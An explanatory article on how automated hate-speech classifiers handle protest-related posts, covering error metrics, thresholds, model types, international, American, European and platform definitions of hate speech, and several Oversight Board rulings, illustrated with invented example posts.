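# Automated hate-speech detection on protest-related posts and the risk of flagging political speech

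## How hate-speech detection works

Hate-speech detection uses software to find posts that attack people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex or sexual orientation. Social media companies use it to enforce their rules, and researchers use it to measure how common hate speech is. It relies on a classifier, a program that labels a post or scores how likely it is to be hateful. Laws, platform rules and research datasets define hate speech somewhat differently, but nearly all include attacks on people for belonging to a group.

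Posts about protest movements are hard to classify because people on both sides write in anger and name the racial or religious groups that the dispute is about. A classifier may flag a post that is not hateful (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). Four kinds of post matter most. The examples below are invented and set during a week of marches after a police shooting.

| Kind of post | Invented example | Hate speech? |
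|---|---|---|
| A supporter's anger | "Third night of marching. Racists run this police department. Burn the whole system down." | No: the target is an institution |
| An opponent's criticism | "These marches are a disgrace. The organisers lie about the police and wreck people's shops." | No: the target is a movement and its conduct |
| Counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate | "A man at the march yelled 'Black people are animals' at my son. Shame on everyone who laughed." | No: the author quotes hate to condemn it |
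| Hate against people linked to the movement | "Look at who is marching. Black people are animals." | Yes |

The counter-speech and the hateful post contain the same four words, and the most violent wording in the table belongs to the supporter. (Whether "burn the whole system down" breaks a separate rule on threats is another matter.)

### From post to decision

The first step is collecting posts, which is trivial for a platform because it already holds them. Researchers have to gather theirs, often by searching for hashtags or keywords. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) instead started with all 375 million public tweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022 and selected 540,000 for people to read.

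Data collection also determines what information the classifier receives. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta researchers, includes a prompt with fields for the post author's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. Many research classifiers receive only the post's text.

Suppose the classifier gives the supporter's post a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is an estimate of how likely the post is to be hateful, and not of how bad it is. To turn it into a decision somebody has to choose a threshold. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the system marks a post as a violation when

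P(violation | input) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. They set τ on a validation set, a batch of labelled posts kept aside for the purpose, so that the system meets a target for its error rates or for the cost of its errors. With τ at 0.80 the system flags the supporter's post. With τ at 0.85 it lets the same post through.

A flagged post is not always removed. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer. According to its *DSA Transparency Report*, X (formerly Twitter) similarly acts automatically in some cases where a model's past accuracy justifies it and uses human review in the others.

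Some pipelines rank posts instead of applying a fixed threshold. Tonneau and colleagues simulated one in which the classifier scores every tweet, the system sorts the tweets by score and early engagement, and three reviewers independently read each tweet, starting at the top of the list. The cut-off in such a system depends on how many posts the reviewers can read in a working day.

Meta and X both say they also use reviewers' decisions to train their models. If a tired reviewer removes the supporter's post as hate, the next version of the model may be trained on that post as an example of hate.

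### Measuring the errors

Researchers count a classifier's mistakes by comparing its output with labels from annotators, who read posts and classify them under written guidelines. They treat these labels as correct, even though annotators can disagree. Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and used the majority label. Agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

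The communication scholar Anke Stoll describes the standard procedure in her chapter of *Challenges and Perspectives of Hate Speech Research* (Strippel, Paasch-Colberg and colleagues, 2023). Researchers build the model from one part of the labelled posts, the training set, and hold back the rest as a test set. They then run the model on the test set and compare its output with the annotators' labels.

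Suppose the test set has 1,000 posts, of which 50 are hateful. The system flags 60, and 40 of those are hateful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not hateful | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful: 40 / 60, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of hateful posts that the system flags: 40 / 50, or 80%.
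- The false-positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts that the system flags: 20 / 950, or 2.1%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73.

Precision and the false-positive rate are both based on the same 20 wrongly flagged posts, but precision makes the detector look worse. Those posts make up a third of all flags but only about one in fifty of the ordinary posts. The gap between the two figures depends on the base rate, the share of all posts that are hateful, which is 5% here.

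Accuracy, the share of right answers, can be misleading when few posts are hateful. The example system scores 97%, but a program that never flags anything would score 95%, since 950 of the 1,000 posts are not hateful. Stoll calls this the accuracy trap and shows how a researcher could fall into it with a classifier that has found no hateful comments. One remedy is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes with equal weight. On that measure, the example system gets 0.86 and the program that flags nothing gets 0.49.

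Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the threshold is lowered until the system flags 150 of the 1,000 posts, it might catch 47 of the 50 hateful ones. Recall would then rise to 94%, but precision would drop to 31% and false alarms would increase from 20 to 103. When Tonneau and colleagues ran existing classifiers on their tweets in eight languages, they found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. The scores were still useful for sorting, since on average about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. A reviewer who starts with the highest scores therefore finds hate far faster than one who reads at random.

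### Keyword lists

The simplest systems compare each post with a list of words and report whether it contains a match. They need no training, and a moderator can add a new slur on the day it appears. Platforms still use lists for this reason. X, for example, says it uses "heuristics", which are patterns of behaviour, text or keywords typical of a kind of violation, to react quickly to new abuse.

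The trouble with word lists has been clear since at least 2017, when Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues tested one in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a collection of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, and found 33,458 users who had tweeted them. From those users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all, they randomly drew about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term. At least three crowd workers then labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language that is not hate speech, or neither. The researchers told the workers that a word, however offensive, did not by itself make a tweet hateful.

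By majority vote, 5% of the tweets that matched the word list were hate speech, 76% were offensive but not hateful, and most of the rest were neither. A platform that treated every match as hate speech would have been wrong about 95% of the time. Some false matches occurred because the list included words such as "charlie" and "bird". Far more came from ordinary swearing, slurs that people used in everyday talk with one another, and rap lyrics.

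The paper's main contribution was to separate posts into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Earlier projects had tended to group offensive language with hate speech, and a classifier trained on such labels will also confuse the two. The offensive category is the important one for protest posts, because an opponent who swears at the marchers is being offensive, but an annotator with only two categories has to label the post as hate speech or not hate speech.

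### Models trained on labelled posts

A program can derive its rules from examples instead of using a handwritten list. Each example pairs the text of a post with the label that annotators gave it. During training, the model predicts a label for each post, a formula measures how far the prediction is from the annotators' label, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap. The finished model takes in a new post and outputs a probability for each possible label.

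Davidson and colleagues trained a logistic regression, an early type of model, on their tweets. It gives a weight to each word and short phrase, and in their case also to features such as sentiment and the number of hashtags, then adds the weights up. Its overall F1 was 0.90, mostly because the offensive class was large and easy to classify. For the hate class alone, precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61, giving an F1 of about 0.51. The model labeled only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hate, but there were about fifteen offensive tweets for every hateful one, so more than half of the tweets it labeled as hate were not hateful.

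The classifier's mistakes depended on the words in a tweet. It misclassified a tweet by a gay man who was pleased to see an openly queer actor in a leading role, apparently because the tweet contained the words "gay" and "queer". It missed a tweet demanding the deportation of Chinese people from Los Angeles, because the slur in it was rare.

Crowd workers mislabeled one protest tweet in the dataset as hate speech before any algorithm processed it. The tweet asked why nobody was boycotting the racist "redskins", then the name of Washington's American football team, and carried the hashtag #ChangeTheName. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers skimmed it and stopped at the slur. The model classified the tweet as offensive instead.

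Later models use word order and context much better. The best known is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. BERT is first trained to predict hidden words in a huge body of ordinary, unlabelled text. Through this training, it learns to represent each word numerically in a way that depends on the words around it, so "animals" has different representations in a post about a zoo and a post about marchers. Researchers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled posts, so that it learns to use these representations to classify posts as hateful or not. A variant called HateBERT is also trained to predict hidden words in a million posts from banned Reddit communities before fine-tuning.

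*From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) describes BERT-family models as still dominant in hate-speech detection. The paper collects 36 English datasets, with training sets ranging from a few hundred to about 160,000 examples. Some datasets have two labels and others have three or more. Many first label whether a post is hateful and then what kind of hate it is.

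This variety matters because a fine-tuned model reproduces the patterns in its training dataset. Reviewing the evidence in *xList-Hate* (2026), Girón, Miralles and colleagues report that such models do well on test posts from the dataset they trained on but often do much worse on posts from another. This is partly because the models rely on keywords associated with hate, even where those words do not determine whether a post is hateful. A high published score on general abuse is therefore weak evidence of how a model will classify protest tweets.

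### Language models with a written policy

A trained classifier learns its rule implicitly, from thousands of labelled examples. Large language models, the general text systems behind chatbots, can instead take a written policy together with the post and output a verdict, usually with reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that do this with any policy a developer supplies. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes two versions of the method, one that uses the policy text alone and another that adds sample posts that do and do not break the rule.

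For the invented posts above, the policy might allow quoting hate in order to condemn it and state that political movements are not a protected group. The company could change either rule by editing a sentence, whereas changing a fine-tuned model would require relabelling posts and training it again. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describes this flexibility as appealing but the method as too unstable to rely on by itself, partly because people can write posts that manipulate the model's instructions.

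The models that Liu and colleagues trained at Meta write out their reasoning, then a label, then a probability for that label. The reasoning has usually determined the label before the model writes it, so the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, and moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 changes little. One fix is to have the model reason through the same post several times and average the results. Other set-ups give no score. For example, Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for a single verdict per tweet and got high recall with very low precision.

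How prompted language models compare with fine-tuned ones depends on the task. Across 17 tasks, Edman and colleagues report an average score of 55.3 out of 100 for GPT5-mini, working from prompts alone, against 68.5 for the best published systems and 70.3 for a language model they fine-tuned on their pooled datasets. Most of these scores are macro F1. Much of the gap comes from tasks that ask for a dataset's own subcategories of hate, which a model can hardly predict without training on that dataset. On several of the yes-or-no tasks, GPT5-mini was close behind, and on one, HatEval19, it scored ten points higher than the fine-tuned model. GPT5-mini is also a small model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

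Girón and colleagues combine the two approaches. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, starting with whether it targets anyone for a protected characteristic. A small decision tree trained on labelled posts then uses the answers to classify the post. For the opponent's complaint about the marches, the answer to the first question should be "no", and a human can check whether it was.

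Even when the policy is in the prompt, labelled posts are still needed to measure errors and set a threshold. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its models that work from a written policy. Because those models are also slow and expensive, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review.

Platforms now normally combine several detection methods. X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists machine-learning models, heuristics and large language models in one system, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a gradual move to more advanced AI, with people keeping the most complex decisions. One of the standard research tools, the free scoring service Perspective API, will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It supplied the hate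 scores for Tonneau and colleagues, and after it closes nobody outside the company will be able to use it to score new protest posts.

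## Hate speech, insult and political opinion

Whether a flagged protest post is a false positive depends on the definition of hate speech used to flag it. The hateful line from the invented march, "Black people are animals", breaks Meta's rules, may be a crime in Germany and is lawful in the United States.

### International law

The central treaty is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. Article 19 protects freedom of expression. States may restrict it only by law and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals. Article 20 also requires states to outlaw "any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Neither article contains the phrase "hate speech".

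In October 2012, experts at a UN meeting in Rabat, Morocco, agreed on how courts should read Article 20. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, published their Rabat Plan of Action in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). It recommends these definitions:

- Hatred and hostility are intense, irrational feelings of "opprobrium, enmity and detestation" towards the target group.
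- Advocacy requires an intention to promote hatred of the group in public.
- Incitement refers to statements about national, racial or religious groups that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against their members.

The Plan also proposes a six-part test for deciding when speech is serious enough to be a crime. Suppose two people post "Look at who is marching. Black people are animals." One is a teenager with 30 followers, writing on a quiet day. The other is a politician with half a million followers, some of whom are waiting along the route of the march with baseball bats. A court would consider:

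1. Context, meaning the social and political situation at the time. An angry crowd near a march makes the politician's post more dangerous.
2. The speaker's standing with the audience. The politician has some and the teenager has almost none.
3. Intent. Negligence is not enough, and neither is recklessness.
4. Content and form: how direct and provocative the words are, their style, and the arguments they make. The two posts are identical here.
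5. Extent: how public the post is, how many people it reaches, how often, and whether they have the means to act on it.
6. Likelihood, including imminence. There must be a reasonable probability that the words would lead to action against the group, though the action need not actually happen.

Speech has to meet all six parts to be a criminal offence, according to a UN summary, Faith4Rights' *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022). The teenager's post fails on at least speaker, extent and likelihood. The politician's could meet all six if a court were satisfied about intent.

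The text of a post shows its content and form, and perhaps hints at intent. A classifier that receives only the text therefore cannot apply the Rabat test, however accurate it is. The follower counts and bios in the prompt from Meta's researchers would help a classifier assess the speaker and the extent of the post's reach, but not the likelihood of violence.

A state may also restrict some speech that falls short of incitement. Under United Nations guidance, the restriction must be provided for by law, have a legitimate aim such as equality or public order, and be necessary and proportionate. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* urges states to keep criminal penalties for the gravest cases. The Rabat Plan similarly distinguishes three kinds of speech: speech that is a crime, speech that may justify a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and speech that deserves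 no legal penalty but still raises concern about tolerance and civility. Much of what platforms ban as hate speech is of the third kind.

International law protects people but leaves institutions and ideas open to attack. In her introduction to the Plan, the High Commissioner wrote that restrictions should protect members of ethnic, national and religious groups from hostility, discrimination and violence, but not "belief systems, religions or institutions as such from criticism". Article 26 of the Covenant lists political opinion, along with race and religion, among the grounds on which the law must prohibit discrimination, but Article 20 does not include it. A state therefore may not treat marchers worse because of their politics, but Article 20 does not require it to ban hatred of them for their politics.

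### American and European law

The United States has no general hate-speech offence, and it ratified the Covenant with a reservation to Article 20. In the leading case on incitement, *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. The Rabat test also includes intent, likelihood and imminence, but under *Brandenburg*, inciting people to hostility or discrimination is not enough without a prospect of lawbreaking.

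The Court applied this standard to heated protest speech in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had boycotted white merchants from 1966 to press for racial equality. Charles Evers, an organiser for the civil rights group NAACP, told a crowd in 1969 that "we're gonna break your damn neck" if anyone was caught going into the "racist stores". The merchants sued and won in the state courts, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It read the remark as part of a long, impassioned appeal for unity, and noted that the trial judge had found no violence after the speech. People who had committed violence during the boycott could still be liable for it. A classifier given only Evers's remark, without the facts that decided the case, would probably flag it as a threat.

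European law restricts more speech than American law. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against people defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. It does not require that harm be imminent, although states may limit the offence to conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order. The European Court of Human Rights, which also covers countries outside the EU, has long held that free expression includes ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But in *Norwood v. United Kingdom* (2004) it refused to hear the complaint of a man convicted in Britain for displaying a poster of the burning Twin Towers with the words "Islam out of Britain". The judges regarded the poster, which an American court would almost certainly have protected, as an attack on all Muslims that linked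 them to terrorism.

### Platform rules

Platforms are private companies, so they can ban speech that the law protects. Meta sets out its hate-speech rules in *Hateful conduct*, YouTube in its *Hate speech policy*, and X in a single sentence of its general rules.

| Platform | What the rule prohibits | Protected characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Direct attacks against people" | Race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity, serious disease; age if combined with another characteristic; migrants and refugees, against the most severe attacks |
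| YouTube | Promoting "violence or hatred against individuals or groups" | Race, ethnicity or caste; nationality; immigration status; religion; sex, gender or sexual orientation; disability; age; veteran status; having survived a major violent event or lost a relative in one |
| X | Attacks on "other people" | Race, ethnicity, national origin, caste, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity, religious affiliation, age, disability, serious disease |

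None of the three lists includes political opinion or membership of a movement. Apart from veteran status on YouTube, none includes an occupation either.

Meta's rule is the most detailed. Its more severe tier covers comparisons to animals, slurs, claims that a group are violent criminals, and hopes that its members will die. A second tier covers insults, swearing at a group and calls to exclude it. Neither tier requires incitement or probable harm, so the teenager with 30 followers breaks Meta's rule as clearly as the politician does. Meta allows people to quote hate to condemn it, but says it may remove the post if their intention is unclear. The post by the parent who quoted the man at the march is safe from removal only if the moderator or model identifies it as condemnation.

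The definitions also change. According to the think tank The Future of Free Speech (2023), Facebook's first published rule covered "singling out" people by any of nine characteristics, a far lower threshold than Article 20's. A year later the company replaced "singling out" with "attacks". According to Twitter's *Updating our rules against hateful conduct* (2019), when the company, now X, considered banning dehumanising language about any "identifiable group", users objected that the term was too broad. They wanted to be able to use such language about political groups and hate groups. Under the broader wording, calling a protest movement vermin could have broken the rules.

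YouTube removed the words "gender identity and expression" from its hate speech policy in 2025, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube's removal of "gender identity" from hate speech rules* (2025). The policy now lists "gender" without them. A classifier trained on old moderation decisions can keep applying a rule the company has since changed.

### Insults, threats and hostility to institutions

Hate speech appears in the same protest threads as several other kinds of angry speech, which platforms handle under separate rules or leave alone.

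Offensive language can have no target, as in "They've closed the fucking bridge again." Vulgarity aimed at someone does not by itself make a post hateful. In the volume that Strippel and colleagues edited, Dagmara Szczepańska and Marta Marchlewska examine the All-Poland Women's Strike, a feminist campaign that used vulgar language to get attention. They argue that no word is hate speech in itself, and that the classification depends on whether people use it to point out abuse or to degrade a group and incite violence against it.

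An insult to a person, such as "The mayor is a lying coward", may break a harassment rule. X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) prohibits insults and profanity that target others, but states that X will not act on every insulting term. YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* cover prolonged insults or slurs based on someone's physical traits or protected group status. Harassment and hate-speech rules can overlap. Calling the mayor a coward because she is Jewish, for example, is both an insult and hate speech.

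Speech can incite violence without targeting a protected characteristic. "Bring bricks and aim for the drivers" is a call for violence whether the drivers are police officers, strikebreakers or members of a minority. X bans threatening, inciting or glorifying violence in a separate rule from hateful conduct. The supporter's "Burn the whole system down" would fall under the violence rule, if any, and a moderator would have to decide whether it is a plan or a figure of speech. A system whose only output is "hateful" may flag a real threat against police. Removing the post would be justified, but the wrong label would distort any later count of flags used to measure hate.

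Political opinion includes hostility to an institution, an ideology, an occupation or a movement, as in "Abolish the police", "Capitalism is a disease" and "These marches are a disgrace". X says it will not act on criticism of "institutions, practices and ideas" under its harassment policy, and Meta defines hateful conduct as attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions".

### One sentence, five targets

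A substitution test shows the effect of these definitions by changing only who X is in the sentence "X are a bunch of terrorists". The table below covers only hate-speech rules. A named person or company might still sue for defamation in some countries.

| X | Covenant, Article 20 | EU decision | US law | Meta | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter | Not covered | Not covered | Protected | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
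| The police | Not covered | Not covered | Protected | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shell | Not covered | Not covered | Protected | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Kurds | Only if it incites | Only if it incites | Protected | Banned | Probably banned | Banned |
| Muslims | Only if it incites | Only if it incites | Protected | Banned | Probably banned | Banned |

Article 20 and the EU decision do not apply to a movement, a police force or an oil company, because these are not national, racial, ethnic or religious groups. Both can apply to Kurds and Muslims, but a stray remark about either group would still fail the Rabat test for lack of intent, reach or likely harm. In EU countries, a prosecutor would need to show public incitement to hatred, but not imminent violence. American law protects all five versions because the sentence does not call for any action.

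The last two versions are severe violations on Meta's platforms, because the company lists "terrorists" as an example of calling a protected group violent criminals. X's longer policy on hateful conduct lists the claim that all members of a religious group are terrorists as an example of spreading fear about a protected category. YouTube gives no example that matches as closely, but its bans on stereotypes that promote hatred and on conspiratorial claims that a group is evil or malicious would probably both apply.

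Small changes to the sentence can reverse the result:

- "Islam is a terrorist religion" attacks a religion and not its followers, so Meta normally allows it. *Norwood* shows that a European court may treat a slogan about Islam as an attack on Muslims.
- "Some Kurds are terrorists" falls outside Meta's most severe tier, which exempts statements about less than half of a group. The tier also exempts groups described as having carried out violent crimes, such as "the Kurds who bombed the station".
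- "White cops are terrorists" may break Meta's rule although "Cops are terrorists" does not. Meta gives an occupation some protection when a post combines it with a protected characteristic.
- "Veterans are terrorists" would probably break YouTube's rule, because veterans are on its list and the police are not.

"White people are terrorists" is a particularly hard case in assessing activist speech. The platforms' rules protect every race, so the sentence breaks Meta's rule just as it would if it named any other race. Liriam Sponholz, in another chapter of the volume from Strippel and colleagues, defines hate speech as a symbolic attack on historically or systematically marginalised groups. By her definition, a post attacking white people in a country where they have long held power is not hate speech. A researcher using her definition would count Meta's removal of the post as a false positive,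 while Meta would count it as correct.

### Can a movement's name stand for a group?

In the substitution test, the movement gets the same result as the oil company. The argument for treating it this way has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Hate-speech rules protect people from attack because of a protected characteristic.
2. Supporting a movement is not a protected characteristic.
3. So an attack on a movement, or on people for supporting it, is not in itself hate speech.

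The conclusion applies equally to people who call the marchers terrorists and to marchers who say the same of a pro-police campaign. It does not determine whether such a post is a threat, harassment or a lie.

The second premise is true of the Covenant, the EU decision and the three platforms, but not of every law. Germany's offence of incitement to hatred also protects "sections of the population", which German courts interpret to include groups defined by their politics or occupation. The post must also incite hatred or violence against the group, or attack its members' human dignity, in a way that could disturb the public peace. One argument for protecting political groups is that it is unfair to protect only religious believers, since religion is also a matter of belief and people can leave a church as they can leave a movement. One counterargument is that democratic politics consists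 largely of attacks on movements and parties, and a rule against hating them would be hard to apply without suppressing ordinary opposition.

A more difficult objection is that the name of a movement can stand in for the group it speaks for. Consider two more invented posts:

- "BLM are animals. They smashed every window on Main Street."
- "BLM are animals. Send them back to Africa."

The first post is a crude insult to people accused of rioting. The second tells "BLM" to go back to another continent, which makes sense only if "BLM" means Black people rather than the political movement. If a moderator looks only at the name, the two posts have the same target, and anyone can attack Black people by writing "BLM" instead.

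The second post does not refute the argument, because it uses the movement's name to attack people for their race, and the ordinary rule applies. Meta allows for such cases when it says it treats some words as proxies for protected characteristics "based on local nuance". Whether the name is a proxy has to be judged from how the author uses it. References to ancestry, skin colour or foreign origin suggest that it is, since a movement has none of these. So does calling a Black passer-by "BLM" when he has nothing to do with the march, or leaving white marchers out of the attack. References to what the movement did or wants suggest that the author means the movement itself.

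An attack sincerely aimed at a movement is not hateful just because most of the movement's members share a race or religion, even though it mainly affects that group. Otherwise, nobody could denounce a government, church or party whose supporters mostly belong to one ethnic group without being accused of hate. Black critics of Black Lives Matter would be considered to be attacking their own race, and the movement's white supporters would be considered targets of anti-Black hate.

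A careful racist can write "BLM are animals" without leaving any evidence of racist intent. A rule that requires such evidence will miss his post, but if the rule presumes racist intent, it will also flag people who write the same thing because they are angry about broken windows. I see no wording that avoids both errors.

Meta also prohibits attacks on ideas, practices or institutions linked to a protected characteristic if they are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination against people with that characteristic. Its reviewers consider signs such as an election, an ongoing conflict, recent violence against the group and the speaker's authority, which are close to the Rabat factors. Meta says it needs additional information or context to enforce this rule, so a classifier cannot decide such a case from the text alone.

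### Policing dissent and sheltering hate

The word "Zionist" names a supporter of a political movement, but some people use it as a code word for Jews, so a post attacking "Zionists" can be political opinion or hate speech. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would remove attacks on "Zionists" where the word refers to Jews or Israelis and the post uses antisemitic stereotypes or threatens harm. It said that criticism of Zionism as a political movement would remain allowed.

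Khan (2026), in *How Hate Frames Target Marginalized Communities and Police Dissent*, objects that Meta's policy turns criticism of Israel into hate speech and silences Palestinian advocates. In her example, "Islam should be eradicated" could stay up as an attack on a concept, while "Zionism should be eradicated" would come down as an attack on Jews. Under Meta's published wording, both sentences are about ideas and should normally stay up. If moderators remove only the one about Zionism, they are applying the distinction between people and ideas inconsistently. But Khan's claim that Meta automatically flags any criticism of Israel goes well beyond what the policy requires.

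She cites Human Rights Watch's 2023 findings on suppressed pro-Palestinian posts and a 2024 disclosure by Meta employees to show that enforcement is biased in practice. The employees said that automated systems removed harmless Arabic posts while flagging almost nothing in Hebrew. This is evidence of unequal moderation, but not always of a faulty hate-speech definition, because some of the removals she describes were for alleged violence and incitement, which fall under a different rule.

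Governments offer clearer examples of hate-speech law used against dissent. Russia's law on inciting hatred protected any "social group", and prosecutors used it against Savva Terentyev, a blogger who wrote that police officers should be burned in ovens in town squares. A Russian court gave him a suspended prison sentence. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights found that his conviction violated his freedom of expression. The judges observed that the police are hardly a vulnerable minority with a history of oppression, and saw the post as a provocative attack on police corruption. His case is a practical reason to keep occupations and institutions off the list of protected groups. Strippel and colleagues note that autocratic states have cited Germany's 2017 law on online content, the Network Enforcement Act, to justify their own restrictive social media laws.

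The opposing complaint is that platforms let people attack protected groups as long as the attack counts as political opinion. The main evidence is Meta's January 2025 rewrite of its hate-speech policy. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) documents that the company began to allow claims that people are mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, citing "political and religious discourse" as the reason. On the day Meta made the changes, GLAAD, an LGBTQ media advocacy organisation, condemned them as a rollback of safeguards for LGBTQ people, people of colour, women and immigrants.

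The substitution test supports this complaint. Under Meta's current rule, "Kurds are mentally ill" is a banned insult and "Gay people are mentally ill" is allowed. The distinction between people and ideas cannot explain the difference, because both sentences are about people, and ethnicity and sexual orientation are both on Meta's list of protected characteristics. Meta has made an exception for a subject that people argue about politically. One could argue that a ban would remove sincere religious and political views from a live debate, but the same defence would cover many claims about race or religion that Meta still bans. YouTube still prohibits claims that people are mentally "inferior, deficient, or diseased" because of their protected status, although it too may make exceptions for material such as campaign speeches and debates over government actions.

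The two complaints are compatible. The Rabat Plan found that in many countries people who commit real incitement go unpunished while the authorities use vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. It treated both as parts of one pervasive problem and recommended that states define their terms narrowly. Narrow definitions would have helped Terentyev, because the police would not have counted as a protected group. They would not remove Meta's exception, which is already precise. For that, Meta would have to apply its ban on insults equally to every characteristic on its list.

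## Protest slogans and the rulings on them

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Five-member panels prepare the rulings, and a majority of the Board approves them. Meta must follow the ruling on a post but can decline the Board's wider recommendations. The Board picks cases for the questions they raise, so the share of decisions it overturns does not show how often Meta is wrong. But its rulings record who flagged each post, who looked at it afterwards and which facts changed the result, details that platforms rarely publish.

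### An insult to Cuban men

The Oversight Board's *Call for women's protest in Cuba* (2023) concerns a video that a news outlet critical of the Cuban government posted on Instagram in July 2022. A woman in the video calls on other women to join her in the streets. She describes Cuban men as "rats", and as "mares" carrying urinal pots, because they can't be counted on to defend the people the government represses.

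A week later, a classifier for hostile speech flagged the video and sent it to a moderator. The moderator found that it violated Meta's ban on comparing people to animals, which covers men because sex is a protected characteristic. The outlet's account was in cross-check, a programme that gives some accounts extra human review before Meta removes their content. Two more reviewers agreed with the moderator, the second seven months after the first because of a backlog, and Meta took the video down in February 2023. A fourth reviewer rejected the outlet's appeal.

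The Board overturned the removal. Meta's guidelines ban unqualified behavioural statements, which attribute a behaviour to all or most of a group, but allow qualified ones, such as criticism of how members of a group acted in a specific historical event. The Board read the video as a comment on how Cuban men had behaved since the mass protests of July 2021. Experts on the region and members of the public told the Board that Cubans use "rats" and "mares" to mean cowards, and that the woman wanted to shame men into joining her.

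The exception is hard to limit, as an invented post shows: "Muslims are rats. They stayed at home when the city marched against the bombing." This post also ties an animal comparison to a group's failure to act at a particular event, but few people would want to excuse it. The woman's statement differs because she was talking about her own countrymen, wanted them on her side, and chose words that her audience understood as a charge of cowardice.

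The video contained some of the context needed to interpret it. The woman in it called people to the streets and said "we cannot keep allowing the killing of our sons", and the caption carried the hashtag #SOSCuba. The video did not mention that it was the first anniversary of the protests, or that a young man had died days earlier in an incident involving the police. Meta told the Oversight Board that the classifier considers only context "within the post itself" and has no information about world events. Human reviewers were not much better placed to judge the context. Cuban posts went into a general queue for Latin American Spanish, and Meta's guidance told reviewers to remove a statement about a protected group if they could not tell whether it was qualified.

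The ruling records no dissent about the outcome, but a minority of members objected to Meta's policy of treating every group alike. They thought the rule should account for unequal power when ignoring it would silence under-represented people. Their view is close to Liriam Sponholz's definition of hate speech, which covers only attacks on marginalised groups. Meta answered that people disagree about who is "punching up" and who is "punching down".

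### Quoted and reclaimed words

In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional art form that uses woven shells to record stories and agreements. The belt was titled "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", a phrase from Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Indigenous children in the United States. The belt was about the unmarked graves discovered at a former residential school in Kamloops, Canada, and the artist wrote that the "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

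According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt*, two classifiers flagged the post, which no user had reported. One analysed the content and was not very confident that it broke the hate-speech rule. The other used a range of contextual signals to predict that many people would see it. Together, these results were enough to send the post to a moderator, who removed it. A second moderator upheld the removal on appeal.

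Sending popular posts to review at a lower hate-speech score is a sensible way to limit the spread of hate. But it also makes the most popular counter-speech the most likely to be reviewed, which is a problem because moderators do not reliably recognise counter-speech.

Meta admitted the mistake once the Board took the case, and the Board called the post "unambiguously not hate speech". The artist had put the title in quotation marks, explained the history and plainly sided with the victims, so Meta's exception for condemning hate applied. Meta said the post gave reviewers enough information to decide correctly without knowing where the phrase came from, but two of them still got it wrong. Meta could not explain why, because its moderators do not record their reasons.

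Meta could not tell the Oversight Board how often it mishandled counter-speech, meaning posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Its reviewers marked posts as violating or not violating but did not note which allowed posts were counter-speech, so Meta had no ready sample on which to measure errors. The Board pointed out that a system can perform well on average but badly on a small category like this one.

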